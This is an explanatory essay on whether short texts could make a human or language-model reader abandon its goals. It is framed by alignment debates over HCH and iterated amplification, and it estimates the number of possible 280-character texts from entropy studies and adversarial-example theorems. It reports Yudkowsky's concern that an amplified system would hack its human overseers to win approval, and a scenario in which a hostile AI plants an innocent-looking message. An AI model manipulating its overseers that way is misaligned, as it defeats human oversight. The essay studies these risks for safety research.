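# Whether short texts exist that are hazardous to whoever reads them

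## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A hazardous input is a text that, merely by being read, makes a given reader abandon its goals, act against its interests or suffer harm. The reader may be a person or a language model (an AI system that learns from a large body of writing to predict and produce text). Long texts such as scriptures and political manifestos have changed people's goals for centuries, but it is much less clear whether a sentence or two could do the same. In his essay *HCH and Adversarial Questions* (2022), David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, asked whether any string of 280 English-language characters, the length of a tweet, would change a thoughtful reader's goals on the spot.

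Udell asked this question because he was studying a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The proposal relies on a very large number of short messages and on every reader of them staying honest.

### Humans Consulting HCH

The ideal form of the proposal comes from *Humans Consulting HCH*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself too. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what that person would conclude with far more time to think than anyone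 has.

The hierarchy is useful only when each copy of Hugh asks for something smaller than what it received, because no work gets done if Hugh just passes his question on. One commenter on the post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove, but could if he had three lemmas. He sends out three questions. The copy who receives the first lemma needs three smaller ones and sends those out, until some copy gets a statement it can prove directly and the copies pass their proofs back up. Another commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if each copy had one day to think and ten questions to send down. Christiano guessed something like going from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic.

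Nobody can build HCH, because it calls for unlimited copies of a person, but a training method called iterated amplification would approximate it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a loop. A person receives a question, splits it into sub-questions, gives each to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined result, so that it learns to produce by itself the answer that the person and several copies produced together. The person can handle harder questions with the improved model, and the loop starts again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version closest to HCH as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

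The evidence that this works is thin. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples. But they concede that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

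### How one bad sub-question could spread

The case for trusting such a hierarchy is that every copy has the same values, so if the person at its root would not deceive those who consult him, neither will a billion copies of him. If an input changes one copy's values, the argument no longer holds for that copy. He still answers questions, but he chooses his answers to serve some other end, and the copy above him sees the answer without the day of thought behind it. The copy above can catch a false proof of a lemma fairly easily by checking it, but a slanted judgment about which of two policies is fairer is much harder to catch.

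The answer itself could also be a hazardous input. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, one reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever receives it into returning the same answer. Such a text would pass from level to level until it became the top-level answer. Christiano replied that the definition of HCH does allow more than one solution in some cases, and that if there is a bad one, somebody has to rule it out. In the trained version, the damage would continue after the question was answered, because the model learns from the combined answers, including corrupted ones.

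The number of copies makes all this worse. Ten levels with ten questions per copy comes to about 1.1 billion copies, each reading a question. If one question in a million were hazardous to this person, more than a thousand copies would read one. At one in a billion, the chance that at least one copy would read one is still about two in three. These figures assume that the questions are independent draws, which they wouldn't be, since copies working on the same problem ask similar things. Still, they explain why someone might worry about inputs so rare that no living person has come across one.

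Christiano recognized this danger. Another of his posts, *Universality and security amplification*, uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the scheme, thought the danger might come from inside the amplified system itself. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines a hierarchy of people of modest ability, each living for one day, that ends up running a system much smarter than any of them. If that system learns to win their approval, he expects it to hack them by default, because they "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can jointly carry out a harmful search. He said amplification works only if it can add capability without such a search, and he hoped experiments would show whether it can.

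### Udell's three kinds of adversarial question

Udell's term for the problem comes from machine learning, where an adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. He illustrates it with a model that detects bone tumours in X-rays. If all its training images came from one hospital's machine, the model may have learned to rely on a faint tint in them. Images from another hospital could then cause errors by accident, and someone who knew about the tint could adjust the colours to steer the diagnosis.

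The same thing can happen with text. A language model receives its text, called a prompt, as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An adversarial example for a language model is a prompt, or part of one, that leads the model to do what its developers trained it not to do. Unlike a person converted by a text, who stays converted after reading it, the model ordinarily "changes its goals" only while the text remains in the prompt, because processing a prompt does not alter its stored parameters.

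An adversarial question is one that changes a researcher's mind about his goals so thoroughly that he stops answering in good faith. Udell cites *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) for the problem and discusses three kinds of adversarial question.

The most familiar are convincing ideological arguments, which need not be sound. Such arguments exist, since speeches and manifestos have led some people to drop their old goals and take up new and very demanding ones. Udell thinks it would be much harder to do this with a tweet than with a book, though he isn't confident that no tweet could do it to anyone. He considers the risk to HCH manageable because its builders would pick a level-headed researcher, warn him about arguments that could shift his values, and copy only his working frame of mind. A commenter on the essay pointed out a gap in the reasoning about length.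 The first 280 characters only have to get the reader to ask for more, and the reader can then be converted in instalments.

Credible threats worry Udell more. In his example, a researcher in the hierarchy runs a powerful theorem prover to check his models of the world. It returns a valid proof that unless he acts in a certain way, many simulated copies of him will live his life up to this moment and then be tortured forever. He looks for an error and can't find one. Staying calm doesn't protect him much, since a careful reader is likely to follow the proof. As Udell says, nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this type. The example also fits the 280-character question rather badly, because a tweet could hold the threat but very probably not the proof that would make it credible.

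The remaining kind has no particular subject and covers whatever an unconstrained search of all possible strings might find. Some of these would be coherent texts that express ideas alien to human thought. Others would be meaningless runs of characters that act on the brain, somewhat as flashing lights can set off a seizure. Udell believes there are strings of this kind that would turn a human reader. He offers no example, only the general argument that natural selection did not build the brain to be secure and that people have explored only a tiny fraction of possible ideas.

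He thinks hazardous short texts probably exist but are rare, because almost every short string is nonsense that affects no one. A sufficiently powerful search could plausibly come across one, and the risk depends heavily on how the search proceeds. He compares picking library books at random with reading the ones an adversary recommends, and a reader of the recommended books is far more likely to be converted. He still calls the problem tractable, and proposes rules that keep the copies away from dangerous topics, extra copies that inspect the others' work, and limits on message length.

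One reply to the essay pointed out that a hostile AI system outside the hierarchy could run the search itself and send in an innocent-looking message. Udell answered that he had assumed no such adversary had access. That assumption may be reasonable for a closed research tool, but it excludes most situations in which people and language models read. Another reply questioned the analogy with adversarial examples, which are almost impossible to eradicate but matter little when nobody is looking for them. Its writer was more concerned about patterns that repair themselves, such as ideas that people correct when a copy comes out slightly wrong. These patterns need no adversary, and they would resemble exaggerated human nature more than flashing lights. Udell largely came to agree.

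### Hazardous inputs and information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named a related idea, the information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Reading the sequence does not harm the reader; the danger comes from the knowledge and falls mostly on other people. A hazardous input, by contrast, can be false or meaningless, and it harms the reader first.

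The two categories overlap. In Bostrom's example, a blackmailer cannot coerce his target until she learns of the threat. The message that informs her is true, and reading it exposes her to coercion. Udell's theorem would work in the same way. Bostrom also allows for harm that comes from the particular structure of human brains, with photosensitive epilepsy as a real example. He relates this to the old motif of harmful sensation, found in the myth of Medusa and beliefs about the evil eye. A 1969 Monty Python sketch supplied a written version, a joke so funny that whoever reads it dies. Bostrom separately lists inputs that make a non-human information system misbehave, which is close to what a hazardous input is for a language model.

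The weakest definition of a hazardous input is easy to satisfy. Bostrom describes a mother on her deathbed whose son has died in a faraway war. Just reading a letter with the news would harm her, and the letter could be much shorter than 280 characters. Udell asks about a stronger effect, a change of goals in a thoughtful reader who may even be on guard. Whether a text is hazardous also depends on the goals the reader had beforehand. A sound moral argument that changes someone's mind is a hazard to an organisation that relied on their earlier views, but the change may well be an improvement by the reader's own standards.

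### Four separate claims

Even if such texts exist, several further steps are needed to show that a capable system could use them against people, and each step depends on a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that a hazardous text exists. It is true for a given reader if a single string harms that reader, however long it would take to find. It does not require a universal input, a text that harms most readers. The other claims all require this one, but none of them follows from it.

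Density is the share of hazardous texts among those drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution has to be stated because density can differ enormously between, for example, strings of random characters, ordinary English sentences and the questions a researcher might ask his copies. Hazardous texts could exist in all three and still be too rare in each for a reader to find one by chance.

Whether anyone can find such a text depends partly on density, the share of texts that are hazardous. A blind search tests texts at random, and the average number of attempts it needs is one divided by the density, so a density of one in a million means about a million attempts. A guided search uses gradients, scores or a model's predictions to choose which text to test next, and it can need far fewer attempts if near misses are recognizable. Millions of attempts are feasible on a language model but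 not on a person, so anyone searching for texts that work on people would probably need a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real reader.

An attacker who has such a text may still be unable to use it. The text has to reach its intended reader, get past any filters, and work on that reader in their state of mind at the time. A text that works on a surrogate may have no effect on the intended reader. Even a text that reliably makes a reader abandon their goals may be of little use to an attacker who needs the reader to adopt particular new ones.

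## How many short texts are there, and how many make sense?

The widest count of short texts includes every string of 280 characters, whether or not it makes sense. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are 27 choices for each character, which gives 27^280 strings, or roughly 10^401. Including all shorter strings adds only about 4 per cent. An alphabet of 93 characters, enough for capitals, digits and punctuation, raises the total to about 10^551.

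Language models receive tokens rather than letters, so for them it makes more sense to count sequences of tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 200,000^20, or about 10^106, possible sequences of 20 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports that one open model's tokens average 4.79 characters on web pages. At that rate, 20 tokens of ordinary English come to about 96 characters, and a 280-character tweet would take about 58 tokens. A random sequence of tokens is still nonsense, but it is a jumble of words and word fragments rather than of letters.

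### Shannon's guessing game

Counting the coherent texts is harder, because nobody can list them. The usual approach is to estimate their number from the entropy of English, which is the average amount of information per character, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and n bits can pick out one option from 2^n. If all 27 symbols were equally likely at every place, each would carry 4.75 bits. English letters carry far less, because a reader can often predict the next one. For example, the letter after a "q" is almost certainly "u".

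In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon used a guessing game to measure how predictable English text is. In a simple version, a person guessed each letter of an unfamiliar passage once and then learned the right answer. The person got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In the version Shannon used for his measurements, the person kept guessing until they found the letter. On one passage of 102 symbols, 79 took a single guess and only eight took more than five.

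The numbers of guesses are useful because they preserve the whole text. Suppose the guesser has a twin who thinks in exactly the same way. Given only the list of numbers, the twin could reconstruct the passage by guessing in his usual order at each place and stopping at the number on the list. The list therefore carries as much information as the passage. It also consists mostly of ones, which makes its information easier to estimate. If qᵢ is the share of letters that take i guesses, the entropy F of the next letter lies between two bounds:

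Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Both bounds are zero if every first guess is right, and exactly one bit if half the letters take one guess and half take two. Shannon proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser, though his rough calculations suggested that it holds for people too.

Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters each from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and added a test in which the guesser knew roughly 100 preceding letters. The entropy of a letter was between 3.2 and 4.0 bits when no preceding letters were known, between 1.2 and 2.1 when 14 were known, and between 0.6 and 1.3 when roughly 100 were known. In that last case, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

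Shannon's experiment was small, given how much rests on it. His only subject was his wife, according to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that 100 predictions for each length of context, the number Shannon used, tend to give too low a value because rare letters may not turn up at all. They extrapolated to very long contexts and got an upper bound of about 1.41 bits from their full data and 1.22 from the 1,000 best sessions. They preferred 1.22 because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, and some of their online guessers were probably careless.

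Betting on the next letter reveals more about a person's predictions than guessing it does. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet at odds of 27 for 1, so that the growth of their winnings showed how much probability they had placed on the right letter. Two people who bet on a longer passage gave estimates of 1.26 and 1.30 bits per letter. The method is so laborious that when Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up.

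### From bits to a number of texts

A common middle estimate is 1.1 bits per character. At that rate, 280 characters carry 280 × 1.1 = 308 bits, so there are 2^308, or about 10^93, coherent texts. Of the 10^401 possible strings, about one in 10^308 reads as English. The two appearances of 308 are a coincidence. The result is very sensitive to the estimate because the bits are in the exponent. Each extra tenth of a bit per character multiplies the number of texts by 2^28, or about 270 million.

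| Bits per character | Bits in 280 characters | Coherent texts | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 210 | about 10^63 | one in 10^338 |
| 1.1 | 308 | about 10^93 | one in 10^308 |
| 1.5 | 420 | about 10^126 | one in 10^274 |

Shannon's own bounds lead to nearly the same range. The opening letters of a text are the hardest to predict, which raises the average entropy per letter of a short text. His bounds for the first 15 letters sum to between 23 and 37 bits, whereas a flat rate of 1.1 bits per letter would give 16.5. If the bounds then fall evenly until the hundredth letter and stay level after that, a text of 280 characters carries between 207 and 415 bits, or 0.74 to 1.48 bits per character.

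Even the lowest of these totals is far more texts than anyone could read or test. A billion machines, each checking a billion texts a second since the Big Bang, would have got through about 4 × 10^35.

### Estimates made with language models

A language model can play Shannon's game without repeated guesses, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers give the model a real text, look up the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and convert that probability into bits. A token with a probability of one in eight counts as three bits. The average number of bits per token is an upper bound on the entropy, since an imperfect model gives the right token less probability, on average, than a perfect one would.

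Scheibner and colleagues measured the number of bits needed per character with four open models on web pages, and with one or more of them on encyclopedia articles, poetry and other collections. With about 100 characters of context, the number was within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had thought it levelled off at around that length, but it kept falling as the models received more of the preceding text, and on web pages it was still falling at about 10,000 characters. Poems needed more bits per character than web pages, and for them the number does seem to level off.

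A letter becomes easier to predict when thousands of others come before it, perhaps because words depend directly on words far back in the text, as when a name from the first page returns on the fifth. Another possible explanation is that a longer context makes the subject and style clearer, which narrows the choice of every later word. Scheibner and colleagues lean towards direct dependence but treat the other explanation as a serious alternative. They also found that a rising fraction of tokens become almost certain as the context grows.

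The low values from long documents don't justify lowering the count for short texts, because a standalone tweet has no earlier pages to make its words predictable. The four models' estimates also differ most when they have fewer than 100 characters of context, which is the case for more than a third of a 280-character text. Language models have therefore improved the estimate much more for long documents than for short ones.

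In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used the model Llama-3.3-70B to measure 925 stories from the online forum Reddit. For each story, they added up the surprisal of its tokens, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. They plotted these totals against story length, and the slope of the line was 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. At their figure of three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, or between 10^78 and 10^104 texts of 280 characters. At 4.79 characters per token it would be only 0.77 bits per character, so a good part of the spread comes from converting tokens into characters.

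They also try to explain why English is so predictable. They had a language model divide each text into a few coherent chunks, then divide those chunks again until it reached single words. They compared the resulting trees with trees made by cutting texts at random places. Random trees with at most four branches at each division best matched the chunk sizes in the Reddit stories. These trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, almost the same as the measured value. Children's stories, which have lower entropy, fitted trees with fewer branches, and poems, which have higher entropy, fitted trees with more. The match is striking, although the random trees represent only where a text is cut and not which words it contains. This suggests that the hierarchy of ideas in a text accounts for much of its predictability, but some of the agreement could be luck.

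*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives a third estimate, measured without a language model. It compares 4,341 long texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, with 197 long pieces of prose by OpenAI's GPT-5. Chattopadhyay reduced all the texts to 27 symbols. For each text, a program recorded which symbols followed each recurring sequence of letters, grouped the sequences that had similar continuations, and averaged the uncertainty about the next symbol. The average was 0.77 bits per character for the human texts and 0.74 for the GPT-5 texts.

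At 280 characters, those figures give about 10^65 texts for human prose and 10^62 for GPT-5 prose, so a gap of 0.03 bits becomes a factor of about 340. This does not show that GPT-5 has a narrower range than human writers in general, because all its samples came from one set of instructions for writing narrative, while the human books span many authors and subjects. The standard deviation among the human texts was 0.12 bits, four times the gap. The absolute values may also be too low, because a sequence that occurs only a few times in a document can look more predictable than it is. Chattopadhyay dropped the rarest sequences, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

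Chattopadhyay also cites a direct count, by Louwerse, of about 5 × 10^21 interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words. Entropy gives a similar figure for texts of roughly that length: at Zhong and colleagues' rate, 20 tokens carry about 51 nats, which corresponds to 10^22 texts. About one in 10^84 of the 10^106 possible token sequences would then be coherent. Two such different methods could easily have disagreed by many orders of magnitude, but their agreement is only weak support for either estimate, since Louwerse's count is simplified and the opening tokens carry more nats than the average.

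### Typical texts and possible texts

All the entropy-based totals count only typical texts, leaving out those that are possible but very unlikely. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. Each flip then carries about 0.47 bits, so the calculation used for English gives 2^47, or about 10^14, sequences of 100 flips, although 2^100, or about 10^30, are possible. The 10^14 are the typical sequences, those with roughly ten tails, and together they account for nearly everything that anyone flipping the coin would see. The total omits a sequence with 50 tails, for example, because it is so unlikely.

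Randall Munroe, in *Twitter*, a 2013 instalment of his science column *What If?*, applied the calculation to tweets when their limit was 140 characters. He found about 10^200 strings of letters and spaces, and 2^(140 × 1.1), or about 2 × 10^46, meaningfully different English tweets. Bob Moore, commenting on *How many possible English tweets are there?* (2013) on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that Munroe's second figure would be right only if all possible tweets were equally likely. A set of N texts has its greatest possible entropy, log₂ N bits, when every text is equally likely. Real tweets differ enormously in probability, so there must be many more than 2 × 10^46 of them to reach the same entropy, which makes Munroe's figure a minimum.

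Moore's argument also applies to texts of 280 characters. Strictly, the minimum number of texts should be calculated from a lower bound on the entropy, but the language-model figures are upper bounds. Shannon's lower bounds, extended as above, give 207 bits, or at least about 10^62 texts.

Another commenter, J.W. Brewer, illustrated the difference with the unfinished sentence "I am reading a boo". The next letter is very likely to be "k", and entropy reflects that. But the sentence could also continue with "boolean-algebra textbook" or "booster seat's assembly instructions", and it would make just as much sense. A different comment noted that people abbreviate on Twitter, so tweets may carry more information per character than edited prose. The estimates above come from books, newspapers, web pages and stories, so this is another reason they may be somewhat low for tweets.

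Jon Wilkins, in *How Many English Tweets are Actually Possible?* (2013), tried to count possible texts directly. He assumed 170,000 English words and seven characters per word, so a 140-character tweet holds 20 words. If any word can follow any other, there are 4 × 10^104 possible tweets. If only a fifth of the vocabulary can follow each word, there are 2 × 10^91. For 40 words, or 280 characters, the same restriction gives about 10^182 texts, compared with the entropy estimate of 10^93.

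That is probably much too high for coherent texts. The one-fifth is a guess, and a series of words can express no idea even if each word can acceptably follow the one before. Wilkins's other argument is more persuasive. He took the 103-character opening of Keats's *Endymion* and replaced its nouns, verbs, prepositions and adverbs while keeping its grammar. That alone gives 10^38 tweets, and adding three adjectives brings the number to 10^47, more than Munroe's total for the whole language. Many of the results are absurd (in one, a jar of butter eats a button), but a competent speaker can understand a good number of them.

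The number of coherent texts of 280 characters therefore lies between about 10^62 and 10^182, and nobody has a good way to narrow the range further. Even at the top of that range, only one string in 10^219 would be coherent, so almost every string is nonsense. The uncertainty matters more for the other half of the question, which concerns sensible texts that nobody has written. Udell worried about ideas alien to human thought. A text expressing one would be very improbable as ordinary English, so entropy estimates, which researchers base on what people already write, give such texts almost no weight.

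Counting texts also overstates the number of different ideas. Munroe noted that "Hi, I'm Mxyztplk" is a valid sentence for somebody with that name, but hardly a different message from "Hi, I'm Mxzkqklt". A Language Log reader called Matt complained that the entropy method doesn't settle whether "I like pie" and "I liek pie" count as one tweet or two, so it is unclear what the figure of 2 × 10^46 counts. Paraphrase has a larger effect than spelling. If a text has 20 places where either of two words would do, about a million strings express the same idea. But dividing 10^93 by a million still leaves 10^87, and even if 100 of the 308 bits determined only the wording, there would be about 10^63 distinct ideas.

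Whether to count ideas or strings depends on how a hazardous text would work. If it works through its meaning, as an argument or a threat does, most paraphrases should be hazardous too, so we should count ideas. If it works through its exact sequence of characters, changing one letter might make it harmless. It also wouldn't have to make sense, so we should count all 10^401 strings.

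## Does the size of the space prove that hazardous texts exist?

In the argument from size, the expected number of hazardous texts is the number of texts times the density of hazardous ones. The middle estimate is that there are about 10^93 coherent texts of 280 characters. If the density were 10^-40, about 10^53 of them would be hazardous. The fact that nearly all texts are harmless therefore doesn't refute the argument, because even a density far too low to measure would leave more hazardous texts than people could ever read.

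But nobody has measured the density, and 10^-40 is only an example. In a set of 10^93 texts, the density is either zero or at least 10^-93, because the smallest number of hazardous texts above zero is one. So anyone who assumes even a density of 10^-93 is already assuming that a hazardous text exists. Someone who doubts that any exist will put the density at zero, which gives no hazardous texts however large the space is.

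The expected number of hazardous texts can be huge even for someone who is nearly certain that there are none. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in a million to a density of 10^-40 and the remaining probability to a density of zero. Her expected number is 10^47, but she is 99.9999 per cent sure that the true number is zero.

For some readers, the density of hazardous texts is zero, even though the range of possible inputs is enormous. A program that adds up the digits of a 280-digit string can receive 10^280 different strings, and none of them makes it return a negative total. We know this from how the program works, without trying any strings. A person's goals may have some similar protection. If replacing them always takes weeks of repetition or the company of other believers, for example, no 280-character text can do it alone.

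The same can happen in a system that learns from examples. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One type of network in effect multiplied each of a point's 500 squared coordinates by a coefficient and checked whether the total exceeded 1. It classified every point correctly if and only if every coefficient lay between 0.59 and 1. A network of this type trained on 50 million points had all 500 coefficients in that range. Another, trained on one million, made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range, so there were points it would get wrong. The infinite set of possible points was the same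 for both networks, so its size can't explain why only one of them had errors.

### Natural selection and unexplored ideas

Besides the size of the space, Udell relies on his points that natural selection did not make the brain secure and that people have explored few possible ideas. He thinks it would be remarkable if they had already come across all the most moving texts.

The point about security has some support from machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with coefficients that produced no errors and then trained it in the usual way. Its average score on test points improved, but after 1,000 training steps a search could find errors. Training mainly improves performance on typical inputs, so it does little to remove an error that almost never comes up. Similarly, natural selection would not have acted against a weakness that nothing in our ancestors' surroundings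 ever triggered, because it would not have reduced how many children they had. Photosensitive epilepsy suggests that some such weaknesses have survived.

Selection probably did act against other weaknesses. People have lied to, threatened and flattered one another for as long as they have had language, and a listener whose goals any clever sentence could overturn would have fared badly. This is reason to expect resistance to the kinds of message people produce, but not to messages that only an unusual search would find. Udell's premise therefore makes a density of exactly zero harder to believe, but it doesn't provide a density to multiply by 10^93. A system that nobody designed to be secure may still lack this particular kind of flaw.

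He is right that people have read very few of the possible short texts. Suppose ten billion people have each read ten million of them, or about 400 a day for 70 years. That makes 10^17 texts, or one in every 10^76 possible coherent texts. Almost certainly, nobody has read the most moving possible text. But just as the tallest possible human is probably taller than anyone who has lived, but not ten metres tall, the most moving possible text may still not be moving enough to change a thoughtful reader's goals.

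How much stronger the most powerful unread text would be depends on how quickly strong effects become rare. Suppose the effects of texts on a reader follow a bell curve. The strongest of 10^17 texts would then be about 8.5 standard deviations above the average, and the strongest of 10^93 about 20.5. Multiplying the number of texts by 10^76 would make the strongest effect only 2.4 times as strong. If instead an effect ten times as strong were always a thousand times as rare, the same increase would make the strongest effect about 10^25 times as strong, which is more than any brain could register. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

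### Would people have noticed?

A natural reply to Udell is that if short texts could do this, somebody would have noticed by now. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three helps to show how strong this reply is. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if the event has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 3/n. For example, if a drug harms none of 300 patients, it probably harms fewer than one in a hundred.

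If people have read 10^17 short texts without such an event, the density of hazardous texts among those they read is below about 3 in 10^17. The 10^17 is only the guess above, and the trials are not fully independent, since a slogan that a million people read is still one text. The bound also assumes that people would have recognized every case. If they had noticed only one case in a thousand, the limit would rise to 3 in 10^14. It is also unclear which cases should count, since a man who abandons his career after reading a one-line message may have been close to doing so for years.

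Still, the bound implies that if the questions in a hierarchy of 1.1 billion copies were no more dangerous than what people usually write, the chance that even one copy would read a hazardous question would be below one in 30 million.

The bound doesn't cover texts that nobody would write, because nobody has sampled them. It also can't rule out a very low density of hazardous texts among ordinary ones. At a density of 10^-40, the chance that any of 10^17 texts would be hazardous is one in 10^23, so people would almost certainly have noticed nothing even if such texts exist.

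Random testing found no errors in another of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres, but a search found them easily. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, so by the rule of three its error rate was probably below 1.5 in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along it in small steps, each in a direction that made the network's answer worse. On average, they reached an error only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

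### Why rare errors can be close to almost every input

Errors can be very rare and still be close to almost every input because of a property called concentration of measure. The measure of a set is the probability that a random input falls in it. In a concentrated space, almost every input is close to any set whose measure is not tiny.

As a simple case, suppose a reader goes wrong on exactly those sequences of 100 coin flips that have 62 or more heads, which is about 1 per cent of them. At least half of all sequences have 50 or more heads, and changing at most 12 flips in any of these produces an error. In 10,000 flips, about 1 per cent of sequences have 5,117 or more heads, and 117 changes are enough. The share of flips that an attacker has to change therefore falls from 12 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

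No other arrangement of the errors would be safer, because any other set of the same size is within 12 changes of at least as many sequences. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) used this fact in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* to prove a limit for every classifier, meaning any system that sorts inputs into categories. If a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of random sequences of n bits, an attacker who can change 1.52√n bits can make it wrong on at least half of them. For very long sequences, 1.17√n changes are enough, as in the coin example.

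Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar limit for their spheres. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At 99 per cent accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit to only 0.23. The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method for classifying such spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

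The result closest to text comes from Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. It covers sequences of n independent symbols from any alphabet, where the distance between two sequences is the number of places in which they differ. If S is a set of bad inputs and μ(S) is its measure, the share of all inputs within b changes of S is at least:

1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ(S)

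A bad input need not be one that a classifier gets wrong. As Mahloujifar and colleagues note, their results extend to any undesired event, so S could be the set of texts that make a reader abandon its goals. For sequences of 280 independent symbols, the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of inputs that are hazardous | Changes that bring at least half of all inputs to a hazardous one |
|---|---|
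| 1 in 100 | 39 |
| 1 in a million | 64 |
| 3 in 10^17 | 105 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 162 |
| below about 1 in 10^122 | no guarantee, even with all 280 symbols changed |

The formula divides by μ(S), so it works only if hazardous inputs already have some measure. The theorem therefore can't establish that hazardous inputs exist, only that almost every input is near one if there are enough of them. When they are rare, "near" can mean changing 162 of a text's 280 characters, which produces a different text. An attacker might still care that hazardous inputs are nearby, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an efficient algorithm can find them in spaces of this kind, provided they are not too rare.

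Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not assume that the symbols are independent. They treat an image with n pixels as a point in an n-dimensional cube, with each pixel between 0 and 1. Their theorem applies to any category that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. With a probability of at least 1 − 2Ue^(−ε²/n), a random image from that category is either already misclassified or can be moved to another category by some change to at most ε pixels. U measures how tightly the category's images cluster, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube. If n = 280, ε = 30 and U = 1, the theorem's conclusion holds for at least 92 per cent of the category's images.

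This theorem applies even if the classifier makes no errors beforehand, but it requires the other categories to fill at least half of the cube. So again there must be a large set for the images to be close to.

### Do the theorems apply to images, texts and brains?

Researchers developed these theorems to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs cover only specific distributions, not the ones that produce images or voices. Gilmer and colleagues also found that an ordinary network's errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were much closer to the images than the geometry required. They constructed a set that contained 1 per cent of the images and was at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. The network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but its errors were at an average distance of only 1.3.

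Later measurements support this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate from samples how concentrated a collection of images is. In most of their tests, the best existing classifiers were much easier to fool than concentration alone would require. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their best theoretical classifier still had an error rate of 18.1 per cent under attack. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered that figure to 6.3 per cent and concluded that concentration is "not an important factor" in the weakness of existing classifiers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the limits can't be understood without the images' labels, which the concentration estimates ignore. The theorems remain valid, but they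 seem to explain little about the images that prompted them.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a larger space of possible images does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which vastly increases the number of possible images of that size. They proved that the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits is exactly as vulnerable as the best one for the originals, once the permitted change grows in proportion to the image. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many pixel values as one enlarged version of the digits (3,072 against 3,136), yet classifiers for them were far easier to fool, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the photographs. Similarly, typing every letter four times turns a 70-character message into a 280-character one. There are far more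 possible strings of that length, but the message is no more hazardous to its reader.

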